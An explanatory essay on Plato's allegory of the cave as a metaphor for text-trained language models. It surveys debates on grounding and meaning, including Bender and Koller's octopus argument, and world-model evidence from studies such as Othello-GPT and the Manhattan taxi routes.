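# Plato's allegory of the cave as a metaphor for language models learning from text

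## Plato's story and how it is applied to language models

Socrates tells the allegory of the cave at the start of Book VII of the *Republic*, Plato's dialogue on justice and government, written around 375 BC. In the story, prisoners have spent their lives watching shadows on a cave wall, cast by objects behind them, and take the shadows for the whole of reality. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers and essayists have compared those prisoners to language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A text-only model has had no images, sound or action to learn from, so its relation to the world seems roughly like the prisoners' relation to the objects behind them. People who use the comparison disagree about what follows from it, partly because most retellings leave out parts of the story.

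### The story in the *Republic*

The passage runs from 514a to 520a in the numbering scholars use to cite it, which most translations print in the margin. In Paul Shorey's English translation from the 1930s, which FSCJ's *The Allegory of the Cave* reprints with those references, Socrates begins by asking his companion Glaucon to compare human nature "in respect of education and its lack" to the scene that follows (514a).

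In Plato's story, prisoners have sat in an underground cave since childhood, chained by the legs and neck so that they can see only the cave wall in front of them (514a–b). A fire burns above and behind them. A road runs between the fire and the prisoners, with a low wall beside it like the screen that hides puppeteers. Other people walk along the road, some talking and some silent, and hold up tools and stone and wooden figures of humans and animals above the low wall (514b–515a). The fire casts the shadows of these objects onto the cave wall. When Glaucon remarks that these are strange prisoners, Socrates answers that they are "like to us" (515a).

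If the prisoners could talk to one another, they would think that the names they used belonged to the things they saw going by (515b). The Greek is uncertain here, but Shorey, in the notes to his edition of Plato's *Republic*, takes the general sense to be clear: the prisoners believe they are naming shadows, while the names really apply to the objects that cast them, and beyond those to the things the objects are copies of. The cave also has an echo, so when a carrier speaks, the prisoners think the voice comes from the passing shadow (515b).

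Then someone frees one of them. Facing the fire hurts his eyes, and when he has to say what each carried object is, he is at a loss and thinks the shadows he saw before are more real (515c–d). Someone drags him up a steep path into daylight (515e), where his eyes adjust gradually. He first sees shadows, then reflections in water, then the things themselves, then the night sky and finally the sun, which he concludes is somehow the cause of everything he used to see (516a–c).

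The detail that matters most for language models is a contest among the prisoners, which the freed man recalls as he looks back. They gave honours and prizes to whoever was quickest to make out the shadows and best at remembering which ones usually came earlier, later or together, and so best at guessing what was coming (516c–d). The freed man no longer wants such prizes. If he goes back down, his eyes fill with darkness, he judges the shadows badly, and the others laugh and say that the trip has ruined his sight. They would kill anyone who tried to lead them out, if they could get hold of him (516e–517a), which Shorey reads as an allusion to the fate of Socrates.

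Socrates explains that the prison stands for the visible world, the fire for the sun, and the climb for the soul's ascent to what only thought can reach, with the idea of the good at the top. He adds that only God knows whether this is true (517b–c). He concludes that the soul already has the power to learn, and that education turns this power, together with the whole soul, towards what is real, rather than putting in knowledge as if putting sight into blind eyes (518b–d). Those who have made the climb must then come back down and govern, because the law is meant to serve the good of the whole city rather than the happiness of one class (519c–520a).

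### How a language model learns

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses this example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026): "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…" Words such as "deserved" or "expected" should get a high probability, and "grapes" a very low one.

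Suppose the text continues with "deserved", and the model had given that word a probability of 0.05. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability, and −ln 0.05 is about 3.0. At a probability of 0.5, the error would be only about 0.7. A separate program computes how each of the model's adjustable numbers, called weights, contributed to the error, then changes them slightly so that the model would give "deserved" a higher probability next time. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights. Developers train models of this size on web pages, books, video transcripts and whatever other text they can find.

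*LLMs Unplugged* (2026) traces the basic idea to the mathematician Andrei Markov, who showed that text has a measurable statistical structure, and to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Between 1948 and 1951, Shannon generated imitation English from the frequencies of single letters, then letter pairs, then longer runs. The results looked more like English as the runs got longer.

In the modern debate, *grounding* is the connection of words to the things they are about, through perception, action or some other link. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) traces the worry about grounding to Stevan Harnad, who asked how abstract symbols come to have meanings and answered that they get them from a direct link to the senses. A *world model* is a model's internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produced its data, which it uses to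 make predictions. A model might predict "deserved" in Mitchell's sentence because "than he deserved" is a common phrase, or because some of its internal numbers represent teachers, students and marks, and one correct guess isn't enough to tell which.

### Matching the parts

Jon Evans gives one of the more explicit versions of the comparison in his March 2023 essay *Language is our latent space*. He treats the numbered tokens as the shadows, language as the puppets, and training as throwing shadows on the wall until the prisoners learn their patterns. Others assign some of the parts differently, as the table shows.

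| In the cave | In the training of a language model |
|---|---|
| The prisoner | The model |
| The fetters | A stock of text that the model did not choose and cannot look behind |
| The shadows | Tokens |
| The carriers | The people who wrote the text |
| The carried objects | Language itself, for Evans; for others, the things people write about |
| The prize for guessing the next shadow | A lower prediction error |
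| The release | Nothing in text-only training; some writers propose images or action |
| The world above ground | The physical world, in most AI versions; for Plato, the Forms |

The prisoners' contest is the part of the story that most closely matches language models. Plato's phrase for what the winners remember, "customary precedences, sequences and co-existences" (516d), could also describe Shannon's letter tables. In his note on the line, Shorey calls this exactly the view of causation associated with David Hume, that our knowledge of causes comes down to remembering what has usually followed what. The passage therefore already contains the dispute about whether skill at predicting a sequence amounts to understanding it. Plato plainly leans towards no, since his champion guesser knows nothing of fires or puppets, yet beats a man who does. But Socrates blames that defeat on the man's eyes,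 which had not readjusted to the dark (517a), and nothing in the scene implies that knowing the objects makes anyone a worse guesser in the long run.

The metaphor fits Plato's story much less well when it comes to what lies outside the cave. McAleer (2020), in *Plato's Republic*, describes the story's structure as a proportion in which a shadow is to the carried object as the carried object is to a Form. A Form is the one thing, treeness for example, that makes every particular tree a tree, and people grasp it by thought and not by sight. Ordinary trees and dogs therefore belong inside the cave, among the carried objects. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Plato saw everyday objects as the pale shadows of ideal forms, whereas in the AI version the real world is outside the cave and streams of data are its shadows. In Plato's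 scheme, a model that worked out from text how dogs behave would still be in the cave, like a prisoner who has only turned towards the fire. The AI claim is therefore more modest than the name "Plato" suggests, and a good deal easier to test.

The story also fits badly because it is about education. Plato's prisoner can already see and needs someone to turn him round, whereas a network starts from random numbers and gets its abilities from the data, which is closer to the picture of teaching that Socrates rejects. No one in the story leaves the cave by getting better at the contest. An unnamed person drags the prisoner out, and McAleer reads the steep path as the training in arithmetic, geometry, harmonics and astronomy that Plato prescribes for future rulers. The argument that better prediction will eventually lead a model to the world behind its text may be right, but it goes against Plato's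 story. The freed prisoner's duty to return and govern also has no obvious counterpart in training a model.

A smaller difficulty with the metaphor is that Plato's prisoners can see the shadows they name, while a text-only model has only the words.

### Kulveit's second cave

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, addresses this in *The Cave Allegory Revisited* (2023), a short post for readers without a technical background. He keeps humans in Plato's cave, watching shadows, which now stand for what we perceive through our senses. GPT, the OpenAI model family behind ChatGPT, is in a second cave below the first. It is a blind oracle that sees no shadows but hears the people above talking and tries to predict the next syllable.

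Kulveit finds it remarkable that such an oracle learns a lot about the world outside both caves. His explanation is that a model of that world helps the oracle predict conversations about it. The oracle also learns about the speakers, since their styles and habits shape what they say next. He thinks learning about the speakers is in some sense easier, because they are nearer.

He draws three lessons. The first concerns telling fact from fiction. People in the upper cave do not only discuss the shadows in front of them; they also talk about Middle Earth, or about how the shadows would look if things were otherwise. A human listener can check such talk against the wall, where dragons never appear. GPT hears about dragons often and has nothing to check against, so to predict well it has to stay unsure whether a speaker is describing something real. An observation by Ramidi and Scharp shows why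 the words alone may not settle it. "Dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in the numerical representations that a model learns from English, and its Portuguese equivalent lies near the matching Portuguese words. A word for something that does not exist gets as orderly a place among its neighbours as any other. (Whole documents do carry clues, of course: novels read differently from zoology textbooks.)

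The second lesson is that the oracle must work out who is speaking. The same words might come from a child telling a fairy tale or a chief executive addressing a company. A person in the room could see which, but the oracle has to infer it from the words. Kulveit adds that people would be worse at this than GPT. He uses the point to explain why early GPT models confused their users. People shouted instructions down a tunnel and expected a reply, but the oracle guessed what somebody might say next. This worked passably because answers tend to follow questions in ordinary talk. ChatGPT fixed the setting in advance as a conversation between a human and a helpful AI assistant. On Kulveit's account, the oracle still predicts what comes next and has not become the assistant, although a friendly mechanical doll is now fitted over the mouth of the tunnel.

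The third lesson, possibly the most important in his view, is that the oracle need not stay in the lower cave. He expected that systems would soon see the shadows directly or even act in the world, and would have a clearer incentive to learn what is real. His prediction about seeing came true quickly, and by 2024 GPT-4V and Gemini handled images as well as text. The Decoder reports that a team at Meta and New York University has since used the allegory to argue for going further and training models on several kinds of data from scratch. An argument about what text-only models can learn therefore does not necessarily apply to the systems people now use.

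A footnote to the post reverses the usual moral of the allegory. According to predictive processing, a theory in cognitive science, human minds spend much of their time predicting their own sensory input, and they build rich models of the world by doing so. Perhaps, then, the surprising thing about the first cave is how much its inhabitants learn from mere shadows. If the theory is right, the fact that GPT "only predicts" is not a reason to dismiss it. Any difference between GPT and human minds would have to lie in what GPT predicts, or in what else people do.

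One commenter objected that people also handle things and run experiments, which is how they come to understand even what they cannot see or measure directly. Plato's prisoner can only watch, and ChatGPT resembles him, at least if only its training counts as learning. Mitchell similarly contrasts people, who look for information, with passive predictors of tokens. The objection is a good one, and it counts against Plato's claim that the prisoners are "like to us" as much as against Kulveit, whose humans are still in shackles. It applies less neatly to a finished chatbot. Mitchell also describes a later stage of training in which human workers choose the best of several answers the model has produced, so its own output affects what it learns next. But the model's output then acts only on a rater's opinion, which is still some way from experimenting on the world.

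### Three readings of the shadows

Kulveit had described the idea in a Facebook post on 8 December 2022, about a month before a preprint on the same theme. The preprint's co-author later asked him for credit, so more than one person seems to have reached the idea independently. The metaphor kept spreading after Evans's essay. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) cast training data as the shadows in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and proposed that models are recovering the world outside. Sergey Levine (2025) treated the internet as a shadow of the human mind in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*. Enrique Dans (2026) described text as humanity's shadows on the wall in *Understanding the core architectural flaw in AI system* and called the reliance on it a basic defect.

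These writers use the same allegory but disagree about what a model can learn from text. On one reading, *text hides the world*: a model that has only text lacks whatever connects words to things, however well it predicts. Dans holds this view, and its best-known defence is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on human messages. On another, *text reveals the world*, because past a certain point the best way to predict the shadows is to work out what casts them. On a third, *text reflects human minds*, so a model mainly learns about the people who wrote the text. Kulveit's oracle combines elements of all three readings. It cannot check what it hears, but it still learns about the outside, and it learns about the speakers more easily than about the things they describe.

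## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The best-known argument that text alone cannot teach meaning predates the popularity of the cave metaphor. Many researchers had written that the large language models of the time, such as BERT and GPT-2, "understand" language. Bender and Koller (2020) called this an overclaim in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). Their argument depends on how they define form and meaning.

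Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning is a relation between a form and something outside language. Bender and Koller write this relation as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, each joining an expression *e* to a communicative intent *i* that a speaker can use *e* to convey. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a real window in a room that speaker and listener share, but intents can also concern bank accounts or imaginary worlds.

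The standing meaning of an expression is the part that stays the same whenever people use it. It lies between the words and the speaker's intent, and the listener works out the rest from the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to realise that this means tucking a hand inside a coat.

Bender and Koller claim that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning", and they apply this to both standing meaning and intent. Because the claim is about what the training data contains, they intend it to hold for any model design and any amount of text. It doesn't cover models that learn from text paired with pictures. They accept that a text-only model picks up a reflection of meaning, such as which words are similar.

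### The octopus and the prisoner

In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. It has never seen the things they mention, so it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

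Then the octopus gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But it may have noticed that they appear in the same contexts as "nails" and "mangos", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has no idea what she means, and she would discover the deception if the bear didn't eat her first.

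The octopus is in much the same position as Kulveit's blind oracle, and it would fail the same test as Plato's prisoner, who cannot say what the carried objects are when someone shows them to him. But the octopus's task is harder than the prisoner's, because nothing about the word "coconut" resembles a coconut. The shadow of a wooden horse is roughly horse-shaped, so a prisoner could learn a good deal about shape and movement from the wall.

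The cave also lacks a message, which matters most to Bender and Koller. Nobody there holds up a figure to tell the prisoners something, whereas A and B write to each other for reasons that the octopus misses. The octopus story leaves out the prisoner's release. Nobody shows the octopus a coconut, so we don't find out how much its years of listening would help once it saw one. The octopus also has a body and a life in the sea, which a language model does not, and it has read only two people's messages, while a language model has read millions of people's.

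### What happened to the prediction

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the emergency by giving it a plea from someone who was being chased by a bear and had only sticks. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" They then recast the plea as a conversation with a survival expert and printed the first five continuations. The advice in one was to punch the bear and run to the store, and in another to strap the sticks to one's chest. They also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got seven, six, ten, five and one continuation with no number in it. They thought this addition problem was beyond any pure language model, meaning any model trained only to predict text.

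They were wrong about the arithmetic. OpenAI described GPT-3 the same year, and although it was trained only to predict text, it reliably added two-digit numbers when the prompt included some worked examples. Current models get the sum right and give sensible, specific advice about the bear, but they are weaker evidence of what a model can learn from predicting text alone, because their developers also train them on images and on people's ratings of their answers.

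Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, agreed that the octopus could not help with the bear if it had read only A's and B's messages. But they suggested that it might say something useful about sticks and bears if it had also tapped the transatlantic internet cable and read the world's web traffic for 20 years. Bender and Koller had already rejected the idea that enough text would be sufficient, arguing that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That follows only if a learner without meaning can do nothing except memorise, since a model that generalises from what it has read would not have to memorise every reply.

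Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, treats the prediction that harder questions would expose the octopus as part of the argument. The evidence has gone against Bender and Koller on that prediction. Their claim about meaning is separate, because they define understanding as getting from words to an intent, and a system could in principle give A excellent advice without doing that. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) makes the related point that, on Bender and Koller's definition, systems that deal only in form do not understand, no matter what they do. Good answers therefore cannot refute the claim about meaning, but then the bear example does not support it either. Bender and Koller did write, however, that such a system "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test".

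### A version that can be proved

In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagined training a model on all the Java code on the website GitHub and then asking it to run a program. They thought this hopeless, because code alone doesn't show what it outputs. Colleagues pointed out that real code contains unit tests, in which programmers write down what a piece of code should return. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out mathematically how much an ideal learner could learn from hints of this kind.

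Their learner can make one type of query, called an assertion, which checks whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. For 2+2 and 4 in ordinary arithmetic, the answer is yes. The learner has to turn each expression into a representation using finitely many queries. A second program, which can't make queries, then has to determine from two representations and a context whether the expressions are equal there. If it is always right, the learner has *emulated* the meaning of the language. Emulation requires only that the representations capture which expressions are equal in each context, not what a number is.

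Assertions are enough if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and stops at the first one that has the same value as the expression it was given. It stops at 4 for both 2+2 and 3+1, so both get the same representation, the position of "4" in the list. Expressions with different values never stop at the same string.

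Assertions may not be enough once the value of an expression can depend on its context. The counterexample is a set of short Python programs with a hidden number M. Each program contains some number *n* and a function, `leq()`, that returns True if *n* is less than M. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that the second program can determine when they are equal. If M is infinite, they are always equal. Suppose the learner checks values of *n* up to 1,000 and the answer is "yes" every time. M may be infinite, but it may also be 1,001, in which case the answer becomes "no" at *n* = 1,001. Checking larger numbers still leaves a larger finite M possible, and the learner has to stop somewhere. Its representations will then be wrong for one of the two possibilities.

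The learner must never make a mistake in infinitely many contexts, which is a very demanding standard. Merrill and colleagues note that the problem becomes easy if *n* has an upper limit, because the learner can search for M by repeatedly halving the range. With a limit of 1,000, that takes about ten questions. A person who did not know M would do no better than the learner, even with eyes and hands. So the theorem shows that one kind of evidence can leave meaning undetermined, but it doesn't show that the senses would supply what is missing. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code because the meaning of words like "that" depends on the world as well as the surrounding text.

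### Replies to the premises

Bender and Koller start from the premise that meaning connects language to something outside it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think that meaning comes mainly from how concepts relate to one another, which philosophers call conceptual role. For example, a country could make postage stamps out of glass, make them bigger than a house, or make them entirely electronic, so the stamps a person has seen can't determine the concept. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. A model that has learned how "stamp" relates to "pay", "letter" and "deliver" has an important part of the concept people have. Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach these relations because people's concepts shaped the text, much as gravity shaped the moon's movements and astronomers could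 infer gravity from them.

Bender and Koller already allow for intents about abstract and imaginary worlds, so some of Piantadosi and Hill's examples don't count against them, such as the objection that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" mean something although there is nothing to point to. Piantadosi and Hill also concede that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. The remaining dispute is partly over whether the part it does have should be called meaning. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can determine what a model means from its training data, so researchers have to look at how its internal states relate to each other. Later work did this with Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in a board game. Ramidi and Scharp answer the octopus argument in a similar way, by pointing to similarities between what text models and image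 models learn separately.

Another premise is that a text-only model receives only form. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the text comes with a history. Suppose that ants happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and that a student called Luke texts you the same sentence. Luke knows nothing about Peano beyond this one line he has read, which is wrong because Gödel proved the result. Yet Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. His word refers to Peano because he got it from people who got it from others, in a chain leading back to Peano himself. Philosophers call this view externalism. It also explains how people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms. A model's training text has the same kind of history, so its "Peano" may refer to Peano too, provided that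 the model counts as part of the community that uses the name, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open.

Their reply bears on the names that Plato's prisoners give to the shadows (515b). For an externalist, the names refer to shadows if the prisoners made them up while watching the wall. But if the prisoners picked them up from the carriers' echoing voices, the names may refer to the objects, and the prisoners are wrong about what they are talking about, rather like Luke. Plato doesn't say where the prisoners got the names. A language model is much closer to a prisoner who learned them from the carriers, since people wrote the text it learned from.

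This account requires little for reference, however, and the octopus's words could refer to coconuts even if it were unable to find one. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that their question differs from Bender and Koller's. They ask whether a model's words refer, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn what words refer to. Inheritance also has a limit, which Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call the novel reference problem in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). If a model invents a new name for a new thing, no earlier speaker can have supplied the name's reference.

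Sahlgren and Carlsson object to the split between form and meaning. They think that understanding covers several abilities. When someone carrying a heavy box calls out "door!", one listener might be able to use the word in a sentence, another might be able to point at the door, and a third might see that the speaker wants it opened. Text can teach some of these abilities without the others. They also accuse Bender and Koller of dualism, of putting meaning in a mental realm behind the words. They argue that if intentions affect which words people choose, a model can learn those effects from the words.

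The charge of dualism seems unfair, since a window is not a mental object. The argument about effects is better but incomplete, because different intentions can leave the same traces in a text, just as an infinite M and an M of 1,001 give the same answers up to 1,000. Sahlgren and Carlsson themselves accept that a text-only model could neither recognise a bear nor act in response to one.

### Harnad's demand for senses

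Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, is surprised by what ChatGPT can do but still denies that it understands. In his original argument, someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary could go from one definition to the next forever without learning what any of the words mean. Definitions help people who already know some of the words, and Harnad thinks those words must be connected directly to things through the senses and movement. His version of the Turing test therefore requires a robot that is indistinguishable from a person in its dealings with the world as well as in its words.

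This suggests an answer to the example of Luke, who has met other people even though he has never met Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen describe a harder case, in which Izzy has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to accept him as a speaker. Anyone who shares Harnad's view presumably has to deny that Izzy's words mean anything to him, or doubt that he could have learned to write them.

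Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a position between these views. They argue that models work around the grounding problem without solving it, by drawing second-hand on the world experience of the people who wrote the text. How much of that experience text can convey is partly an empirical question. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite studies of people born blind, who learn about the appearance of animals from language. These people's knowledge agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions and is weakest on colour. Blind people have other senses, so this is only a rough guide to what a text-only model could learn.

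### What images and action would add

Dans makes the popular case for going beyond text in an essay that also ran as Fast Company Middle East's *This is AI's core architectural flaw*. He argues that more text only gives models more shadows, so they will keep inventing facts. He says companies should build world models that simulate the results of an action, such as how a port closure would affect deliveries, and use language models as the interface. But the inputs he lists for these world models include spreadsheets and business records, which people also write.

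His description of models that only read is also out of date, because leading models no longer learn from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), often uses "LLM" for systems that process images and tool commands as well as language. Bender and Koller themselves expected that adding pictures or records of interaction would let a model learn more of what words mean.

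Many multimodal models start as language models and get images later, so it is hard to tell what the images contributed. To find out, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch in *Beyond Language Modeling*, the Meta and New York University paper that invokes the cave. The models learn to predict text and to generate images from random noise. Each multimodal model received about 520 billion tokens of text and the same amount of other data, which might be raw video, captioned pictures, or a mixture that also included video labelled with actions. For comparison, one model received only the text.

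Adding video or captioned pictures to the training data made little difference to how well the models predicted text. On unseen web pages, the model trained with raw video did slightly better than the text-only model, and the one trained with captioned pictures did slightly worse. Tong and colleagues attribute the worse result to the unusual language of captions. On a second collection of writing, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone. If lacking pictures badly hurt text prediction, one would expect adding them to help more, at least in models of this size (about 1.5 billion parameters in use at a time).

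In the experiment, captioned pictures were essential for answering questions about images and for producing them. This fits a prediction by Bender and Koller. They imagined giving a model English text and many unrelated photographs, then asking it how many dogs in a picture were jumping, and thought it would fail without something to connect the words to the pictures. The experiment doesn't fully test that prediction, because the component that converted images into numbers had already learned from images paired with language.

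The models also learned to predict what a camera would see after a given movement. According to The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video*, they did this competitively with only 1% of task-specific data, and could follow the instruction "Get out of the shadow!" though nothing like it was in their training data. But vision needs a lot of data, and the estimated need relative to text grows 51-fold between models of 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

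Watching people use a language may not be enough to learn it either. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. In another study, infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person who interacted with them, but not from Mandarin television or radio. A learner that can act can also test its guesses, for example by handing someone what it thinks is a coconut and seeing how they react.

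But giving a model cameras and arms doesn't guarantee that it will connect words to what it sees. Xie and Alanwar tested a robot-control model that receives images and a written instruction. In a scene where only the instruction showed which task to do, it completed the right task in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout had been enough to identify the task during training, it ignored a changed instruction every time. A different robot model followed the changed instruction in 28% of the same trials.

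## The argument that a model can work out what lies behind the text

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued the opposite view in March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), they recorded it the day after GPT-4 came out. Sutskever said that to learn the statistical correlations in text really well, a network trained to predict the next word has to represent the process that produced the text, even though it may seem to learn only the correlations. "This text is actually a projection of the world," he says in Alan D. Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023).

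Sutskever's example was a detective novel in which the detective announces the culprit's name on the last page. He argued that a model which gets better at predicting that name must be understanding the plot better. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he applied the same reasoning to writers. What people write comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor would learn about them too.

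According to this argument, text contains patterns caused by events in the world and people's thoughts about them. Training favours whatever lowers the prediction error. Learning simple patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, lowers it only so far, and after that a model can improve only by representing what caused the patterns. A model that predicts well enough must therefore contain such a representation.

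The argument most needs evidence that a model runs out of simpler ways to improve. Someone who has read enough detective novels might guess the culprit fairly often by always naming the least likely suspect, without following the clues. The text may also fit more than one explanation, as the answers up to 1,000 did in Merrill and colleagues' hidden-number example. Nobody can write down the full state of the world that produced the internet, so researchers have mostly tested Sutskever's claim in small artificial worlds where they know the right answer.

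### A board behind the moves

The best-known of these tests uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. Its vocabulary was the names of 60 tiles, because the four central tiles already hold discs at the start. The training data didn't include the rules, the colours of the discs, or even the fact that the tiles form a board on which C5 is next to C6.

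A game of Othello begins with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens with C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between two black ones and turns it black. White can reply on C4, C6 or E6, each of which traps a black disc in line with E4. The model receives only "C5" for Black's move. The transcript can't record which disc changed colour, because D5 isn't in the vocabulary. In Plato's terms, the moves are the shadows and the board is the object that casts them.

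There are far too many possible Othello games for a model to memorise them all. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also trained a version without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

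To find out whether the model represented the board, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some fact from a model's internal numbers, in this case whether a given tile is empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified 1.7% of tiles, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights. This comparison is necessary because even a random network passes on some information about the moves, and a probe can learn to work out part of the board from that information itself.

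But even if a probe succeeds, the information it finds might be a by-product that the model doesn't use to make its predictions. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one tile, then checked which moves the model predicted.

In the example above, suppose they edit the numbers so that D5 is white again. No legal game leads to that position. On the edited board, C6 is no longer legal for White, while B5, D3 and F5 become legal. If the model uses its representation of the board, its predictions should change to match.

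The model's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited boards almost exactly. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edited positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't, counting each illegal move the model predicted and each legal one it missed. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position in the first group and 0.06 in the second. Predictions made without the edits, scored against the same boards, averaged 2.68 and 2.59. This is much better evidence for a world model than the probe alone, because the model predicted the right moves even for impossible boards, which no game in its training had led to.

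The probes that worked so well were small neural networks. Simpler probes, which only take a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, misclassified at least 20% of tiles. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a simple probe worked far better when the labels were changed from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. It then classified 99.6% of tiles correctly, whereas with the old labels it never did much better than 75%.

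The two sets of labels contain the same information if you know whose turn it is. But a weighted sum can't convert one set into the other, because "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. The relative labels also suit the game because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single list of numbers to the model's internal state, which worked as well as the more complicated edits.

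They also found that, from about the middle of a game, the model often arrived at the right moves before its internal numbers represented the right board, which doesn't fit their other findings. Near the end, most empty tiles are legal moves, so the model may use a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. But editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions, which suggests that the model uses both the board and some simpler rules.

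*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to about 3% to 6%. Earlier training on ordinary language didn't help much and often made the models worse at Othello.

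Yuan and Søgaard then tested whether different models represented the game in the same way, by mapping one model's internal numbers onto another's. The similarity after mapping reached 97.2% for BART and Mistral. They regard this as stronger evidence than the earlier probes, and as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. It seems weaker to me than the interventions, or at least it bears on a different question, because it compares the models with each other and not with the board.

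The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games. BART and Mistral still predicted illegal moves about a third of the time on the random games, so whatever they shared was not yet an accurate representation of the board.

### Good directions and a bad map

The most prominent evidence against Sutskever's claim comes from a study of taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned Manhattan taxi trips into lists of the start, the destination and then each direction of travel. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with random variations to imitate traffic, and a third on routes that wandered at random. All three gave a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

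Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. On a Connect Four board 1,000 rows high, for example, a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. If two routes end at the same corner and the taxi has the same destination, the same onward routes are legal from both. A model with a coherent map should accept the same onward routes in both cases, which would give it a score of 1. The three models scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted the third model's routes, and it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a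 map much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't explain the false streets and flyovers.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-wandering model did contain a good map. They could read the taxi's position from the model's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited those numbers to move the taxi to a different intersection, the model chose the correct turn from there in 93% of test cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

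They explain the bad routes by how the model stores more than 4,500 intersections, which is as overlapping patterns. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training, the pattern for the current intersection becomes weak. The pattern for another intersection can then take over, and the model predicts a turn that is legal only there. Strengthening the correct pattern raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the stricter test from 0.52 to 0.69, still well short of 1.

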